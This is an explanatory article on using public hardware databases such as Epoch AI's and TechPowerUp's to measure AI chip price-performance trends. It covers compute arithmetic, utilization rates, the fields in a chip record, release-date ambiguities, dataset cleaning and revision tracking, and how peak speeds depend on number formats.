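# Using public hardware databases to study AI compute price and performance trends

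## Why track the price of computing power, and which terms are needed?

Public hardware databases list the chips that AI developers use, with each chip's release date, computing speed, memory and launch price. *Machine learning hardware*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, covers over 180 chips. Forecasters use such databases to estimate how quickly computing power gets cheaper, and economists use them to model competition between chip makers and between the companies that build AI systems.

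The price of computing power matters because computation has been one of the main inputs to AI progress. Developers train a model by running data through it many times and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The total computation this takes is called "compute". Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, so developers have used more of it. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), training compute has doubled about every five to six months since 2010.

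A developer can get more compute by spending more money or by getting more for each dollar. *Trends in AI*, a November 2026 dashboard from Epoch AI, reports that training compute for the most advanced language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, training costs have grown 3.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, which is close to the reported growth in compute, although the figures cover different years and some of the agreement is probably luck. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms, and cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter. But no company can multiply its budget by 3.5 every year for long, and once spending growth slows, forecasts will depend more on how fast computing gets cheaper.

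Several forecasts build in this dependence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, converts dollars of investment into compute using a term for operations per year per dollar. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" report, which tried to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, multiplied expected spending by expected compute per dollar. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that Cotra's estimates of both inputs were fairly close, but the forecast was still about twenty years too late, mainly because better algorithms reduced the need for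 compute much faster than the report assumed.

### From a budget to an amount of compute

Four quantities determine how much computation a hardware budget yields:

compute = dollars spent on chips × speed per dollar × running time × share of peak speed achieved

The unit of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP without the "/s" is a count of operations, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as miles relate to miles per hour. The two are easy to mix up. For example, a footnote in *GATE* expands FLOP as operations "per second" while describing a stock of compute.

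The NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip released in May 2020, is a convenient example. Epoch AI's record for the 40-gigabyte version lists a release price of $15,000 and a peak speed of 3.1e14 FLOP/s (310 trillion operations a second) for the 16-bit matrix arithmetic common in AI training. That is about 2.1e10 FLOP/s per dollar. Suppose a company spends $100 million on these chips and runs them for 100 days at 40% of peak speed.

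1. At $15,000 each, $100 million buys about 6,670 chips.
2. Their combined peak speed is about 2.1e18 FLOP/s.
3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so at full speed the chips would perform about 1.8e25 FLOP.
4. At 40% of peak they perform about 7e24 FLOP.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3.1e23 FLOP to train, so the budget would cover slightly more than 20 such runs. The largest run in Our World in Data's 2025 article, xAI's Grok 3, used about 65 times the compute the budget provides. The budget also provides slightly less than 1e25 FLOP, the threshold at which a model faces additional obligations under the European Union's AI Act (*EngGPT2*, 2026).

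The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so real runs fall well short of peak speed. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as the tokens (small chunks of text) processed per second, times the operations the model requires per token, divided by the chip's peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, says 30–50% is typical for large training runs, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40%.

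Individual runs vary more widely than that. One phase of the EngGPT2 training run averaged about 21% on up to 512 A100s, and a later phase about 8%. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reached 56% on the H100, the A100's successor. That is close to the practical limit, since the paper cites an estimate that even matrix multiplication alone reaches at most about 80% of the H100's official peak. Utilization is not always higher on newer chips. Pretraining in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran at 21% of peak on NVIDIA's B300, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, the $100 million yields about 3.7e24 FLOP, and at 56% about 1e25. The A100's database record has no field that would help a forecaster choose between these two utilization rates.

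The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate how much compute another developer's model required, based on the hardware used to train it. OpenAI reported training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one NVIDIA V100 chip running for one day). Epoch AI multiplied this by the V100's peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s, the number of seconds in a day and an assumed utilization of 30%, and got 8.1e21 FLOP.

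The $100 million example leaves out servers, networking and electricity. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that a complete eight-chip A100 server was priced at 1.66 times as much as eight loose A100s. They multiplied this by 1.23 to include the equipment that connects servers to one another. Together the two factors double the cost per chip, so the $100 million buys about 3,270 installed chips and about 3.5e24 FLOP. Electricity matters less, averaging 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy in the training runs they studied.

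The $100 million purchase price overstates the cost of a 100-day training run, because the company still owns the chips afterward. Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run as better chips come out. At their rate of depreciation, that is about 9% of the purchase price, or $9 million. For GPT-4, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run's share of hardware and energy cost $40 million. Readers who see a figure for what a model cost to train should check which of these it refers to.

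### Chips, speed and memory

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI. The calculations in an AI model are mostly multiplications of matrices (grids of numbers), which split easily into parallel pieces. "AI accelerator" is the broader term for any chip used mainly for AI calculations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples.

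A number format, or precision, sets how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less memory and the chip processes them faster. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. AI developers have found that their models still work well with less precise numbers and have moved to shorter formats over time.

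A tensor core is a specialized unit inside the chip for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first generation as multiplying two 4×4 matrices and adding a third, which takes 64 paired multiplications and additions, in each tick of the chip's clock. By convention each pair counts as two operations, for a total of 128 per tick.

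Peak performance is a theoretical ceiling calculated from a chip's design, without running a program. For example, the A100 has 432 tensor cores and a maximum clock rate of 1.41 billion ticks a second. Its peak of 3.1e14 FLOP/s assumes that every tensor core performs 512 operations on every tick.

Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip's attached memory can hold, 40 gigabytes for this A100. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between that memory and the chip, here 1.6e12 bytes per second. Bandwidth belongs in the database because it can limit how fast a task runs. Dividing peak speed by bandwidth shows that the A100 can perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A task that needs fewer operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units idle, and a higher FLOP/s figure would not speed it up. The choice of measure can also greatly change the apparent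 pace of progress. A November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× for compute capacity. The first figure is based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### Dollars and doubling times

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. It can improve even as chips get more expensive. *GATE* gives the H100 a price of about $30,000, twice the A100's launch price, and a speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s, more than three times the A100's. A dollar spent on H100s therefore buys about 60% more speed than a dollar spent on A100s at launch.

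Nominal prices are in dollars of the year of sale, while real prices are adjusted to the purchasing power of one chosen year. If prices in general rise 20% between two chip launches, a $15,000 chip from the earlier date cost $18,000 in the later date's dollars. During inflation, this adjustment raises the prices of older chips relative to newer ones, so price-performance improves faster in real terms than in nominal terms. In Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales since 2023, price-performance grows 49% a year in real dollars and 45% in nominal dollars.

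Analysts often restate a growth rate as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double if the rate stays constant. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year has multiplied by (1 + g)^T after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 30% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. For 49% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues write the formula as ln 2 / β, where β is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the data over time. This is the same thing, since β equals ln(1 + g).

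The gap between doubling times of 2.6 and 1.7 years compounds. After ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by about 14, and growth of 49% multiplies it by about 54.

Some sources report how fast the price of a unit of speed falls, and others report how fast speed per dollar rises. These percentages are not interchangeable. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of computing and storage costs, fits a decline of 30% a year in dollars per unit of FP16 speed. If the price falls to 0.7 of its previous level, a dollar buys 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much speed. Speed per dollar therefore grows by 43% a year and doubles in about 1.9 years. Mistaking the 30% for a growth rate would give a doubling time of 2.6 years.

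The arithmetic is simple, but settling its inputs is difficult throughout this subject. Specification sheets and launch prices both depend on choices. Epoch AI gives the H100 a release price of $34,000 in its overview of AI chips, while its analysis of chip sales, which estimates what buyers paid, uses $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. The choice of speed can matter far more. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses 32-bit figures, and Epoch AI lists the A100 at only 1.9e13 FLOP/s in FP32 without its tensor cores. Even before estimating a trend, an analyst who uses that number and one who uses the 16-bit tensor figure will differ sixteenfold on how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020.

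## Which databases exist, and what does a record contain?

No public database covers every GPU and AI accelerator. TechPowerUp, a hardware review website, tries to list all graphics processors. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* lists only chips with some connection to AI. Neither has sales figures, so Epoch AI publishes sales estimates separately. Wikipedia and VideoCardz, a graphics card news site, also keep lists, which researchers use mainly to find chip models and check the other sources.

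### The main databases

Of these databases, TechPowerUp has the widest coverage. It has sections for desktop, workstation, mobile, integrated and console GPUs, with entries going back to 1995. It also lists rare cards, unreleased cards and cards that manufacturers supply only to computer makers. For a sense of scale, Del Sozzo and colleagues count more than 100 varieties of GPU based on a single NVIDIA generation, Ampere, the 2020 design behind the A100.

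A staff member with the username T4C Fantasy maintains the database and takes corrections from readers in a forum thread, *TPU's GPU Database Portal & Updates*. One reader pointed out that the records wrongly described a whole generation of NVIDIA cards as not supporting DirectX 11 or 12, two standard graphics interfaces, and T4C Fantasy replied that this "should be fixed now". T4C Fantasy began adding launch prices in 2013, but some records lack them, including TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A100 PCIe 80 GB* page. That page does have a "relative performance" score, which puts the A100 level with a 2018 gaming card, the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, and below the RTX 3070. The score estimates how the chip would perform in video games and has little bearing on AI training.

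Researchers who want to republish TechPowerUp's data should ask for permission first. The site's administrator said in the same thread that the site had blocked visitors using Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location, because people were copying the whole database without credit. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat report in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) that TechPowerUp gave them permission to use and share its data.

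Epoch AI's hardware database, launched in October 2024 with data on over 100 accelerators, is much smaller and easier to reuse. According to Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024), anyone can download the records as a CSV file (a plain-text table), which Epoch AI updates daily. A Creative Commons Attribution license lets users copy and adapt the data if they credit the source.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page describes how staff chose which chips to include. They first took every chip listed as training hardware in Epoch AI's separate database of notable AI models. They then added chips that had no documented use in training a notable model but that manufacturers had clearly made for machine learning, judging by the description, the supported number formats or the chip family. According to Epoch AI's main data page, a GPU or TPU also qualifies if a major cloud provider rents it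 out for machine learning. CPUs, the general-purpose processors at the center of most computers, do not qualify.

These rules affect any trend an analyst draws from the data. The database includes a gaming card if someone trained a notable model on it, but omits equally fast gaming cards that no notable developer used. Epoch AI may also add older chips as it documents more old models, so a trend for 2012–2018 could change between two downloads.

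Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each designer sold or delivered in each calendar quarter. It covers NVIDIA from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Each row contains a unit count with its 5th and 95th percentiles, a source link and the date of the last change. It has the same license as the hardware database.

These unit counts are estimates, and the method varies by company. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the estimates for NVIDIA and AMD divide revenue by an assumed average price. AMD disclosed that its Instinct AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. If all $5 billion had come from the MI300X, at the documentation's assumed price of $10,000 to $15,000, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. The real calculation includes several models, but uncertainty about their prices still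 makes the count uncertain. Because these counts depend on assumed prices, researchers can't use them as an independent check on prices.

For Google, You and colleagues estimate spending on TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, the supplier, and divide it by a modeled price per chip. For Amazon, they relied at first on the size of its known data centers, and for Huawei, they combine analysts' figures. Where a company's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each financial quarter and reallocates the units to calendar quarters. This may make a sudden jump between quarters look more gradual than it was.

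Wikipedia's list of NVIDIA GPUs is free to reuse under a license that requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. Anyone can edit the list, but Wikipedia keeps every past version, so it is the easiest of these sources to cite as it stood on a given day. Its coverage is thinner, though. Morand and colleagues found 84 NVIDIA workstation cards there for 2013–2024, compared with 173 in TechPowerUp.

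### Inside the A100's record

Each record in Epoch AI's hardware database describes one version of one chip. The table below shows the example from Epoch AI's guide to the fields. Later sections explain what the speed, memory and price figures measure.

| Field | Value for this A100 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware name | NVIDIA A100 SXM4 40 GB | Includes the version |
| Manufacturer and type | NVIDIA, GPU | Other types include TPU |
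| Release date | 2020-05-14 | First rental, use or purchase |
| Release price | $15,000 | Nominal dollars, no bulk discount |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 speed | 9.7e12, 1.9e13 and 7.8e13 FLOP/s | Without tensor cores |
| TF32 and FP16/BF16 tensor speed | 1.6e14 and 3.1e14 FLOP/s | With tensor cores |
| INT8 speed | 6.2e14 OP/s | 8-bit whole numbers |
| INT16 and INT4 speed | Blank | |
| ML OP/s | 6.2e14 | Fastest format of 8 bits or more |
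| Total Processing Performance | 5.0e15 bit-OP/s | Speed × bits per number |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 4.0e10 bytes and 1.6e12 bytes/s | |
| Intranode bandwidth | 6.0e11 bytes/s | Between chips in one server |
| Internode bandwidth | 2.0e11 bits/s | Between servers |
| Die size | 826 mm² | Area of the silicon chip |
| Thermal design power | 400 W | Roughly the maximum sustained power draw |
| Base, boost and memory clocks | 1,095, 1,410 and 1,215 MHz | |
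| Memory bus | 5,120 bits | Width of the link to memory |
| Tensor cores | 432 | |
| Process size and foundry | 7 nm, TSMC | How and where it was made |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | |

Three more fields link the record to the manufacturer's datasheet, the source for the price, and the AI models trained on the chip. The list for this A100 has more than 60 models, including GPT-4. The price source is worth checking before relying on the price, because Epoch AI takes prices from hardware catalogs, news stories and other documents, which are not equally reliable.

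The two network fields use different units: bits per second for bandwidth between servers, and bytes per second for bandwidth within a server. A byte is eight bits, so after conversion the link within the server is 24 times as fast as the link between servers. Without the conversion, the ratio would appear to be three.

An analyst can use some fields to check others. For example, the A100's memory bus is 5,120 bits (640 bytes) wide, and its memory sends data twice per cycle of a 1,215 MHz clock. Multiplying 640 bytes by two transfers per cycle and 1,215 million cycles per second gives 1,555 billion bytes per second. NVIDIA (2021) lists that figure in its A100 datasheet, and Epoch AI's guide rounds it to 1.6e12. A record that failed this check would probably contain a typing error.

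A blank field can mean that a figure does not apply to the chip or that Epoch AI could not find it, and the file does not distinguish between the two. Software that treats blanks as zeros would give this A100 an INT4 speed of zero. Dropping every record with a blank is also risky, since the chips with complete records are unlikely to be typical. For example, manufacturers publish less about some recent chips, and Morand and colleagues left out NVIDIA's B200 and B300 because they could not find the die areas.

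Epoch AI has added a field to the record since it wrote the guide. The new field, added in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2024) for the hardware data, is an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much work a chip can do when running AI models on long inputs, relative to NVIDIA's GB300. Most of the performance fields repeat or restate a specification, but this one comes from a model with its own assumptions, including four AI model designs and a range of response speeds. A later version of the index could therefore change the A100's score even if the facts about the chip stayed the same.

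### Four versions of the A100

NVIDIA's datasheet lists four versions of the A100, which differ in memory and in how they attach to a server. PCIe versions plug into a standard expansion slot, and SXM versions mount directly on a server board.

| Version | Memory type | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB PCIe | HBM2 | 1,555 | 250 |
| 80 GB PCIe | HBM2e | 1,935 | 300 |
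| 40 GB SXM | HBM2 | 1,555 | 400 |
| 80 GB SXM | HBM2e | 2,039 | 400 |

All four A100 versions have the same listed peak speeds, but the 40 GB PCIe card has 60% more listed peak speed per watt than the 40 GB SXM module. Someone who looks up only "A100" could get either figure. Prices are harder to match to a version because news stories often give a price for "the A100" without saying which one. Epoch AI tries to prevent such mix-ups by requiring a distinct name for each version.

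Names also change over time. NVIDIA used to call its data-center GPUs "Tesla" and dropped the label around the launch of the A100. TechPowerUp has the 40 GB SXM version of the A100 at two web addresses, one with "tesla" and one without, and both contain the same record number, c3506. An analyst who matches records by the name in the address may count this chip twice, which matching by record number avoids.

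### When is a chip released?

Epoch AI defines the release date as the date customers could first rent a chip, use it for machine learning or buy it, excluding pre-orders. Other databases often use the launch date, the day the manufacturer presented the product. For the 40 GB A100, Epoch AI and TechPowerUp list the same date, 14 May 2020.

The "release date" of NVIDIA's 80 GB A100 could reasonably mean any of several dates over about seven months. NVIDIA announced the chip in November 2020, together with two new computer systems containing it. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*, general sales of those systems would start in January, with wider availability in February. The announcement date would therefore place the chip about two months before most customers could get one. TechPowerUp dates the launch of the 80 GB PCIe card to 28 June 2021.

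Even Epoch AI's definition requires some judgment here. AnandTech also reported that, according to NVIDIA, some supercomputers, such as Cambridge-1, were already using the new systems when NVIDIA announced them. If use by a few selected customers counts as first use, the release date moves back to November.

Mixing announcement dates with sale dates can distort a growth rate, whereas dating every chip two months early would not change it. Suppose that speed per dollar quadruples between two chips that went on sale three years apart, which is a doubling time of 1.5 years, or growth of 59% a year. If the analyst dates the second chip by an announcement six months before it went on sale, the gap shrinks to 2.5 years, the doubling time falls to 1.25 years and the growth rate rises to 74%. A few errors like this would hardly matter in a dataset of hundreds of chips over 15 years. They could matter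 a good deal in an analysis of a dozen recent chips, particularly if companies now announce products further ahead of sale than they used to.

### How researchers assemble a dataset

Few studies use a single database unchanged. An early analysis by Epoch AI, which covered GPUs from 2006 to 2021, combined two existing collections. The Median Group, a small research organization, had data on 223 GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. Sun and colleagues had studied over 4,000 GPUs in 2019, and their data included both speed and price for 413 of them, from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Together, the two collections had 636 such records, and the final dataset had 470.

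The other 166 records dropped out in three ways:

- Some GPUs appeared in both collections, so the researchers kept one copy.
- Some records described versions of a product with essentially the same specifications. For example, they treated NVIDIA's Tesla K40c and K40d as one GPU.
- They removed everything before 2006. Most GPUs of that era had no published figure for theoretical speed, and programmers could not yet easily use them for general calculations.

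They also suspected errors in the FP16 speeds of 20 GPUs, which were about one-sixtieth of the FP32 speeds, so they deleted those values but kept the rest of each record. At least some of the deleted values were probably correct, because NVIDIA sold gaming cards in that period that ran FP16 at one sixty-fourth of their FP32 speed. The deletion did not affect the main result, which uses FP32.

The researchers checked the dataset's coverage in two ways. First, they compared its 470 GPUs with a larger set of 1,848 for which they had speeds but not necessarily prices. The speed trends were nearly the same, although GPUs with known prices tended to be faster. Second, they listed 42 GPU models used in 75 milestone machine learning papers and found only 26 of them among the 470, so more than a third were missing.

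Epoch AI published the code behind the charts but said it could not publish the merged data. Other researchers can therefore read the cleaning rules, but they cannot see which 166 records were removed or check the prices in the remaining records.

Del Sozzo and colleagues began with a narrower set of 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s through 2025. They used TechPowerUp and VideoCardz to identify the models. For specifications, they preferred NVIDIA's own documents and used the two databases only when those were missing. For prices, they had to rely on the databases and other collections, including Epoch AI's. This approach is sensible because a manufacturer's datasheet is usually the best evidence of speed but usually doesn't list a price.

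Del Sozzo and colleagues had to infer some values. NVIDIA publishes less about its latest designs than it once did, so they worked out figures for the B100, B200 and B300 from the specifications of server platforms that contain several of these GPUs. Where a document did not say how many operations a tensor core performs per clock cycle, they calculated it from the number of units and the clock speed. They also excluded products that combine a GPU with a CPU. They list the K40c and K40d separately, whereas the earlier Epoch AI analysis merged them. Listing them separately gives the K40 family more weight in a trend that counts every model once, though neither approach is clearly wrong.

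Morand and colleagues documented their cross-checking more fully. They wanted every NVIDIA workstation card from 2013 to 2024, counting data-center models such as the A100 as workstation cards. Their TechPowerUp data had 173 cards and their Wikipedia data had 84, with 83 in both. They added the Tesla P6, which was missing from their TechPowerUp data, to make 174, though TechPowerUp itself may well list it. They used NVIDIA's datasheets to settle disagreements and to confirm the speeds of the most popular families.

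The dataset is good, but for 90 of its 174 cards, most of the information comes from TechPowerUp alone. Morand and colleagues released the data on Zenodo, a public archive that gives each version its own permanent identifier. TechPowerUp had agreed to the release, and Wikipedia's license allowed it.

### Revisions and copies

Database maintainers correct old records as well as add new ones, and they do not always announce the changes. The changelog for Epoch AI's hardware database has two entries, one for the initial publication in October 2024 and one for the new index in October 2026. Between those dates, the database grew from over 100 chips to over 180 without a logged change. A user who downloads the file twice and sees two different prices for the same chip will not find the reason in the changelog. Epoch AI's pages also sometimes give different totals, and one summary of its datasets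 still lists 170+ accelerators.

Epoch AI documents revisions to its sales data much better, and some of them have been large. According to the dataset's *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip in March 2026 from about 2.5 million units to about 1.4 million, after switching to volumes that Amazon had disclosed. The new figure is well below the plausible range of 2 to 3 million given in the earlier documentation. The old method counted about 1.3 million chips in two large data centers and assumed that these were around half of the total, a share that now looks far too low.

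Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it decided that Google had switched to newer models sooner than it had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%. In the same update, it fixed an error in its NVIDIA code that had set prices too high. The lower prices pushed its estimate of H100 and H200 sales above the figure NVIDIA had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total barely changed. Anyone who cites these figures should give the download date.

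Copying between databases is a less visible problem. TechPowerUp has complained about it, and so has the maintainer of GPUZoo, a database of over 20,000 graphics cards. The maintainer wrote in a forum thread, *question about content scraping* (debs3759, 2021), that another website listed exactly the same manufacturers and cards, with the same data. If one database copies from another, agreement between them is no evidence that a figure is right.

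Shared mistakes can indicate a common source. TechPowerUp's record for the 40 GB A100 lists the memory type as HBM2e, but NVIDIA's datasheet lists HBM2, the older version. Technical City's *A100 SXM4 40 GB* page also lists HBM2e, which it may have copied from TechPowerUp, or both sites may have used a third source. The Technical City page also gives 14 May 2020 as the date NVIDIA started sales, while TechPowerUp lists it only as the launch date. It labels this server module a desktop card for designers. A researcher who finds HBM2e on both websites should still trust the datasheet.

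Research datasets can have the same problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI. If their estimate of price growth agrees with one based on Epoch AI's database, the shared prices may explain part of the agreement.

### A reproducible download

Epoch AI's recommended citation includes the date of access, and Our World in Data labels its copy of the hardware data as retrieved on October 10, 2025. A date alone is not enough when the file changes daily, because readers cannot download the earlier version. The following routine takes an hour or two and avoids most of the problems above.

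1. Download the full CSV file and keep an untouched copy with the date in its name. Save the field definitions and the changelog on the same day.
2. Write down which chips belong in the analysis before looking at any trend, including how to treat gaming cards, unreleased products and chips that customers can only rent.
3. Match records by full name or record number, and decide on one rule for versions with nearly identical specifications.
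4. Make all corrections in code, with a source for each one, and leave the original file alone. Keep blanks as blanks.
5. Check the fastest, cheapest and most recent chips against the manufacturer's datasheet and the original price source. These have the most influence on a trend, and a full check of 180 records is rarely worth the time.
6. Report how many records remain after each step, as in "636 records, 470 after cleaning, 91 with both an FP16 speed and a price".
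7. Publish the saved file with the code if the license allows it. For TechPowerUp data without permission to share, publish the record numbers and the date of collection, so that others can at least look up the same chips.

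## What do the performance and memory figures measure?

Most chips in a hardware database have several peak speeds, one for each number format they support. An analyst calculating performance per dollar has to choose one of these speeds, and for the A100 the choice can change the result more than a hundredfold.

### How manufacturers calculate peak speed

Peak speed is the product of three numbers:

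peak speed = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The A100's tensor cores have a theoretical peak performance of 432 cores × 512 FLOP per core per clock cycle × 1.41 billion cycles per second, or 3.12e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. According to NVIDIA (2020), these cores are grouped in fours within 108 blocks of arithmetic units called "streaming multiprocessors".

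The chip also has 6,912 ordinary cores for FP32 arithmetic. Each performs one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak FP32 speed is 6,912 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 1.95e13 FLOP/s.

The unit count must include only the units that work in the product as sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that chip makers include spare units so that they can switch off defective ones and still sell the chip. The full A100 design, for example, has 128 multiprocessors, and using that number would overstate the product's speed by 19%.

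A chip can also be faster than its predecessor despite having fewer compute units. According to Tom's Hardware, each computing die in AMD's MI355X has 32 active compute units, down from 38 in the MI300X. But each unit performs 8,192 eight-bit operations per cycle instead of 4,096, so the die performs 68% more per cycle.

The clock speed is the most optimistic input. Manufacturers use the boost clock, the highest frequency the chip can run at, which is 1,410 MHz for the A100. At the A100's base clock, its default frequency of 1,095 MHz, the formula gives 2.42e14 FLOP/s, which is 22% less. A chip that ran at its boost clock with every unit busy would soon exceed its power limit and overheat, so it slows itself down. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* warned at launch that the A100 might not hold its boost clock under heavy workloads. AMD's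 *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to the company's performance-measuring software, has a similar warning about theoretical peaks. Recalculating every speed at the base clock would not produce realistic figures, because the formula would still assume that every unit is busy on every cycle.

### One price, many speeds

The table below divides the A100's main speeds by the $15,000 release price in Epoch AI's record. The speeds are NVIDIA's own figures, which the record rounds.

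| Format | Peak speed (operations/s) | Speed per dollar | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary cores | 9.7e12 | 6.5e8 | 6.2e14 |
| FP32, ordinary cores | 1.95e13 | 1.3e9 | 6.2e14 |
| FP16, ordinary cores | 7.8e13 | 5.2e9 | 1.2e15 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 3.12e14 | 2.1e10 | 5.0e15 |
| INT8, tensor cores | 6.24e14 | 4.2e10 | 5.0e15 |
| INT4, tensor cores | 1.25e15 | 8.3e10 | 5.0e15 |

The 16-bit tensor figure is 16 times the FP32 one, and both are correct. The FP32 figure suits a program that needs 32-bit precision and can't use tensor cores, and the tensor figure suits the training of a typical AI model. An analyst who relies on TechPowerUp can end up using the speeds of ordinary cores without noticing, since those are mainly what it lists. As the INT4 row shows, NVIDIA published an INT4 speed for this chip, so the INT4 blank in Epoch AI's record is a gap in the data.

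Which of two chips is faster can depend on the number format. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the peak speed of AMD's best data-center GPU of 2025 was 1.12 times that of NVIDIA's best in FP16 and 63 times in FP64, but only about a seventh in FP32.

Total Processing Performance (TPP) is one way to get a single figure. The analyst multiplies the speed in each format by the format's number of bits and takes the highest result. For the A100 this is 5.0e15 bit-operations per second, or 3.3e11 per dollar. All three tensor rows in the table give the same product, because each halving of the bits doubles the speed. United States export rules also use TPP but count it in trillions, which gives the A100 a score of 4,992.

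TPP keeps a chip from appearing twice as fast just because it supports a format half as long. It works less well for chips that are unusually fast in one format. NVIDIA's B300 runs at 14,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 but only 4,500 trillion in FP8, about a third of the speed instead of the usual half. Its TPP is therefore 56,000 (14,000 × 4), although its FP8 speed would give only 36,000 (4,500 × 8). Measured by TPP, the B300 is about 3.5 times as fast as the H100, but in FP8 it is only about 2.3 times as fast.

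### Breaks in the series

Since 2016, NVIDIA has made five changes that raised the top speed on the specification sheet, beyond the usual gains from more transistors.

| Year | Change | First data-center chip | Effect on listed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FP16 arithmetic in hardware | P100 | 2× FP32 |
| 2017 | Tensor cores | V100 | 4× ordinary FP16 |
| 2020 | 2:4 sparsity | A100 | 2×, for suitable data |
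| 2022 | FP8 | H100 | 2× FP16 |
| 2024 | FP4 | B200 | 2× FP8 |

These factors multiply to 64. An analyst who always takes the largest number on the sheet would include the full factor of 64 in the trend.

Before 2016, NVIDIA's data-center GPUs converted 16-bit numbers (FP16) to 32 bits (FP32) before calculating, so programs gained no speed from the shorter format. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the FP32 speed as the FP16 speed for these chips, which seems right because it is the speed a programmer would have got.

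The 2020 chips also introduced TF32, a number format for tensor cores. Despite its name, it uses only 19 bits of each number: one for the sign, eight for the size and ten for the digits. That gives it the same precision as FP16. The A100 runs TF32 at 1.56e14 FLOP/s, eight times its true FP32 speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues label both speeds as FP32, so some of the 2020 jump in their FP32 series comes from using less precise numbers.

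Sparsity is the easiest of these changes to misread, because the higher speed depends on the data. The hardware can skip multiplications by zero, but only if at least two of every four consecutive values in a matrix are zero. AI models don't normally have this pattern. NVIDIA's method is to train a model as usual, set half of its parameters to zero in the required pattern, and then train it a little more to recover its accuracy. NVIDIA reported almost no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks. The method speeds up the finished model but not the original training, and in 2020 NVIDIA still described accurate sparse training as an active area of research.

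Datasheets often print the sparse speed, which users have to halve to get the ordinary, or "dense", speed. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves NVIDIA's sparse figures before comparing them with AMD's own. It is easy to mix the two kinds of speed by mistake. Dividing the H100's sparse 16-bit speed by the A100's dense one gives a ratio of 6.3, while using dense speeds for both gives 3.2.

The usefulness of FP8 and FP4 depends on whether developers can use them. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so a model needs careful handling to work well in FP4. The format was at first mostly useful for running finished models, but in 2026 AMD used an FP4 method to train language models for MLPerf Training v6.0, an industry benchmark. The B200's FP4 speed may therefore have become more relevant to training since the chip came out, even though the chip's database record hasn't changed.

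### Should ordinary and tensor speeds share one trend?

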